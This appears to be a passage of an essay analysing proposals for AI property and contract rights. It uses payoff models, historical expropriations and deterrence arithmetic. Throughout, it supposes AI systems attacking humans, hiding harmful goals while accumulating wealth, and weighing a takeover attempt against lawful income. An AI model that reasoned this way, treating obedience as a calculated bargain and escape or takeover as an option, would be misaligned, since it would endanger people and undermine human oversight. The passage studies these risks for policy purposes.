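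Peace is best for the two sides together, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side ignores it, a side gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing otherwise. Both sides therefore attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's sensible choice leaves both with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get from peace.

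Salib and Goldstein then give the AI systems a right not to be deleted. People still make them work, but treat them somewhat better. In their example, obedient AI systems get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI systems prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI systems alone.

This peace depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. The AI systems would need more than 1,000 to keep obeying, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so no division would satisfy both.

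Even a workable division has a credibility problem, because people could change the law and take back whatever the right gives to AI systems. AI systems that expected this would have reason to attack, and people who expected the attack would have reason to strike first. A contract not to fight would not solve this, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

A government's promise not to take an AI's savings is weak because a government short of money would gain by breaking it, and a legislature could rewrite the law the AI might use to challenge the seizure. Delaware's draft doesn't include even this promise, since it reserves the legislature's power to repeal the companies' status.

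### How growing wealth makes the promise weaker

A state also has to consider how strong the AI may become. Salib and Goldstein call the danger a "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. A side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later has reason to attack while it has the advantage.

Suppose a conflict would destroy 20 percent of everything humans and AI systems own, and the winner would keep the rest. Humans would have an 80 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now would give them 64 percent of the original total on average (0.8 × 80). In ten years, their chance would be only 50 percent. The AI systems could then expect 40 percent from a conflict and would refuse any smaller share, which would leave at most 60 percent for humans. Humans therefore do better by fighting now, when they can expect 64 percent,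 than by waiting.

The government and the AI systems would both gain if the AI systems could promise today to accept 30 percent forever. But once the AI systems were stronger, they could do better by breaking the promise. The commitment problem therefore affects both sides, and lawful saving can make it worse, because each profitable year makes the AI systems more powerful and gives a nervous government more reason to act soon.

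Governments have sometimes made their promises more believable. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped repaying his bankers. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained much more control over royal finances, and government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million by 1697. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that lenders trusted the government more because the king could no longer change the terms alone, although other scholars give the revolution less credit. Wealthy lenders had influence in Parliament, whereas AI systems would have to rely on human owners or customers to defend them.

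### Whether repeated trade does better

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3. A successful attack yields 5,000, but attacking ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

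Trade makes both sides richer, unlike a right not to be deleted, so people have a selfish reason to keep allowing it. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade also reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

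Trade does not guarantee peace even in this model, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, while AI systems are weak and people could easily exploit them. Giving up that advantage would help show that people meant to cooperate.

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes no discounting. More trades can make up for discounting only if the discount is small enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that they generally can. By the earlier formula, endless trades worth 3 each are worth 3/(*r* + *h*) in total, with both rates measured per trade. This total exceeds 5,000 only if *r* + *h* is below 0.06 percent. At 0.1 percent, it is only about 3,000.

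The yearly limit therefore depends heavily on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, a limit of 0.06 percent per trade is about 22 percent a year, so an AI with a 5 percent discount rate could tolerate a yearly risk of loss of about 17 percent. If they trade weekly, the limit is about 3 percent a year, which is below the discount rate, so attacking looks better even if the AI's wealth is perfectly secure. Growth in the value of trade would raise these limits, and Salib and Goldstein expect a lot of growth.

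Salib and Goldstein's model also treats an attack as all or nothing, although a state could freeze one account or raise one tax and continue to trade. An AI that needed money for computing might keep working after losing its savings, so the state could later take its new savings too. To the worry that states would tax AI systems heavily, Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because the governments would lose the benefits those companies bring. But a foreign company can often leave or ask its own government for help. An AI-run company that has built a data center would find it much harder to leave.

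Salib and Goldstein also expect people to override AI rights if an AI does something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. They offer this as reassurance that humanity could reverse rights it granted early. But it also gives a law-abiding AI reason to doubt that its rights are secure, since its wealth could depend on the behavior of every other AI, including ones it has never dealt with.

Repeated trade also requires that people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, even if AI systems were better at everything. For example, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers because its own time was better spent on other work. They concede that this could fail if AI systems ran short of something people need to survive, such as energy. Trade would then offer less protection just as AI systems were becoming more powerful.

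### The Alaska argument

Another reply to the commitment problem is that taking one owner's property frightens all the others. The online essay *The case for AI property rights* illustrates this with Alaska, which it estimates has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. The essay argues that Americans' concern for Alaskans partly prevents this, but that the main obstacle is the economic damage, because nobody elsewhere would feel safe investing if the country could take everything from Alaskans.

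The essay's strongest historical example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, partly because of the civil war, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

The essay uses this reasoning to explain why AI systems might not take human property, since each would fear that its own could be taken next. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, this reasoning does not require AI systems to want human labor. It also suggests that if a government took lawful AI-held wealth, human investors might wonder whether theirs was safe.

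According to the essay, the argument fails if a single AI dominates the world, if AI systems coordinate almost perfectly, or if they can agree on a new rule that protects only AI property. The matching rule for governments would protect only the property of people and their companies, which is roughly the law today. Denying an AI title to property would therefore only continue an existing rule, unlike taking Alaska, which would break one.

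Wealth that an AI directs through a human-owned company is better protected because the company already has property rights. Seizing its assets without compensation would worry other shareholders. A government could avoid causing most of that worry by removing the AI and leaving the assets with the company.

### Owners whom states singled out

Several historical cases help show whether a state can take property from one group without frightening everyone else. In October 1307, King Philip IV of France arrested the Templars, a military religious order that also held deposits and lent money, including to him. The pope dissolved the order in 1312 and gave its property to the Hospitallers, a similar order, which had to pay the French crown large sums to obtain it. Philip had also expelled France's Jews and taken their property in 1306, and he seized the goods of Italian merchants more than once.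 Lenders in France therefore had good reason to fear being next, but this did not stop the king.

Henry VIII closed around 800 English religious houses between 1536 and 1540, after his officials surveyed their income. The crown sold much of the land to nobles and gentry, who gained from the seizure instead of fearing it. When the Catholic queen Mary I restored the pope's authority, Parliament agreed only after the buyers received assurances that they could keep their land. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found in 2021 that parishes with former monastic land later had higher farm yields and more industry, which they attribute to the land becoming easier to buy and sell.

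The United States broke a promise about property during the First World War. In February 1917, two months before entering the war, the government announced that it would respect the private property of foreigners. That October, Congress created the Alien Property Custodian to hold enemy-owned assets, at first largely as a trustee. By the following March, Congress had given the Custodian broad power to sell them. A 1928 law returned much of the property or its proceeds, but after the Second World War Congress refused to return seized German and Japanese assets. American investors could reassure themselves that their own property was safe from such seizures because they would not become enemy nationals.

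Stephen Kobrin counted more than 500 acts of expropriation against foreign firms in developing countries from 1960 to 1979, with some acts covering several firms. The annual number peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell to 17 in 1979. Most governments took only selected firms, often in industries such as oil and mining. Kobrin attributed the decline partly to governments' growing ability to control foreign firms through taxes and regulation. Owners may therefore lose some of the value of their property even when seizures are rare.

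These cases count against the strongest version of the Alaska argument. A state can take property from one group when the boundary is clear and most other owners are confident they fall outside it. A ban on AI systems holding title would have a very clear boundary, but the boundary would be less clear under a law against AI systems "controlling" assets, such as Ohio's bill, so customers of ordinary investment funds might object too.

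Seizures can still harm people outside the group. Salib and Goldstein cite a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of its victims and often pursued merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent to an arrested merchant could not recover their money, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. If a state often seized the assets of AI-run companies, cloud providers might demand payment in advance. This would hurt the companies first, and then the state if it needed their services.

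If a government took one law-abiding AI's wealth, the fear would be greatest among other AI systems. Human investors might not be alarmed, but the other systems would learn that obeying the law had not protected the first. *The case for AI property rights* notes that President Andrew Jackson's government removed the Cherokees despite their treaties with the United States. It argues that other Native American nations then found American offers harder to trust, which made later wars worse.

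### Why reversible wealth may still be safer

Making AI-held wealth impossible to take would create its own danger. An AI could earn lawfully for years while hiding harmful goals, then spend its savings on weapons, political influence or the chips to make itself more capable. If a state could take the wealth, it could correct its mistake in trusting the AI. It could also fine the AI for smaller offenses, which deters an AI only if it has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein see this as an advantage of property rights, and Milei similarly argues that legal status makes AI-run companies easier to govern.

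This benefit depends on the state treating lawful and unlawful conduct differently. Suppose an AI that earns $1 million a year can commit a crime that yields $5 million. If it does, it faces a 50 percent risk each year of losing its income, which reduces the present value of that income to $1.8 million at a discount rate of 5 percent. Together, the crime and the remaining income are worth $6.8 million.

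| Yearly risk if the AI obeys the law | Value of obeying, $m | Value of the crime, $m | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 6.8 | Obey |
| 20% | 4 | 6.8 | Commit the crime |

In both rows, the state has the same power to take the AI's income and punishes the crime equally. The rows differ only in how often the state takes the income of an AI that has done nothing wrong. Independent courts and a requirement to prove wrongdoing can therefore strengthen deterrence, even though they make reversal slower.

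Even when insecurity lowers the value of an AI's lawful income, trying to seize power may be worth less. A state that can freeze an AI's accounts and switch off its machines can probably also stop most such attempts. Suppose success would be worth $1 billion to the AI but has a 0.1 percent chance. The attempt has an expected value of $1 million, well below the $4 million value of a lawful income with a 20 percent yearly risk of loss. The AI would do better to keep working, even for a state that treated it unfairly.

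Developers can also train an AI to dislike deception and violence, which raises *k*. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. An AI that strongly disliked breaking the law might obey it even if a state took everything the AI earned.

The security of lawful wealth would matter more if the AI became more capable. If its chance of success rose to 1.5 percent, the attempt would be worth $15 million. With a 1 percent yearly risk of loss, the AI's lawful income would be worth $16.7 million, so it would still do better to obey the law. With a 5 percent risk, the income would be worth only $10 million, and the AI would do better to obey only if its dislike of failure or of the methods outweighed the $5 million difference.
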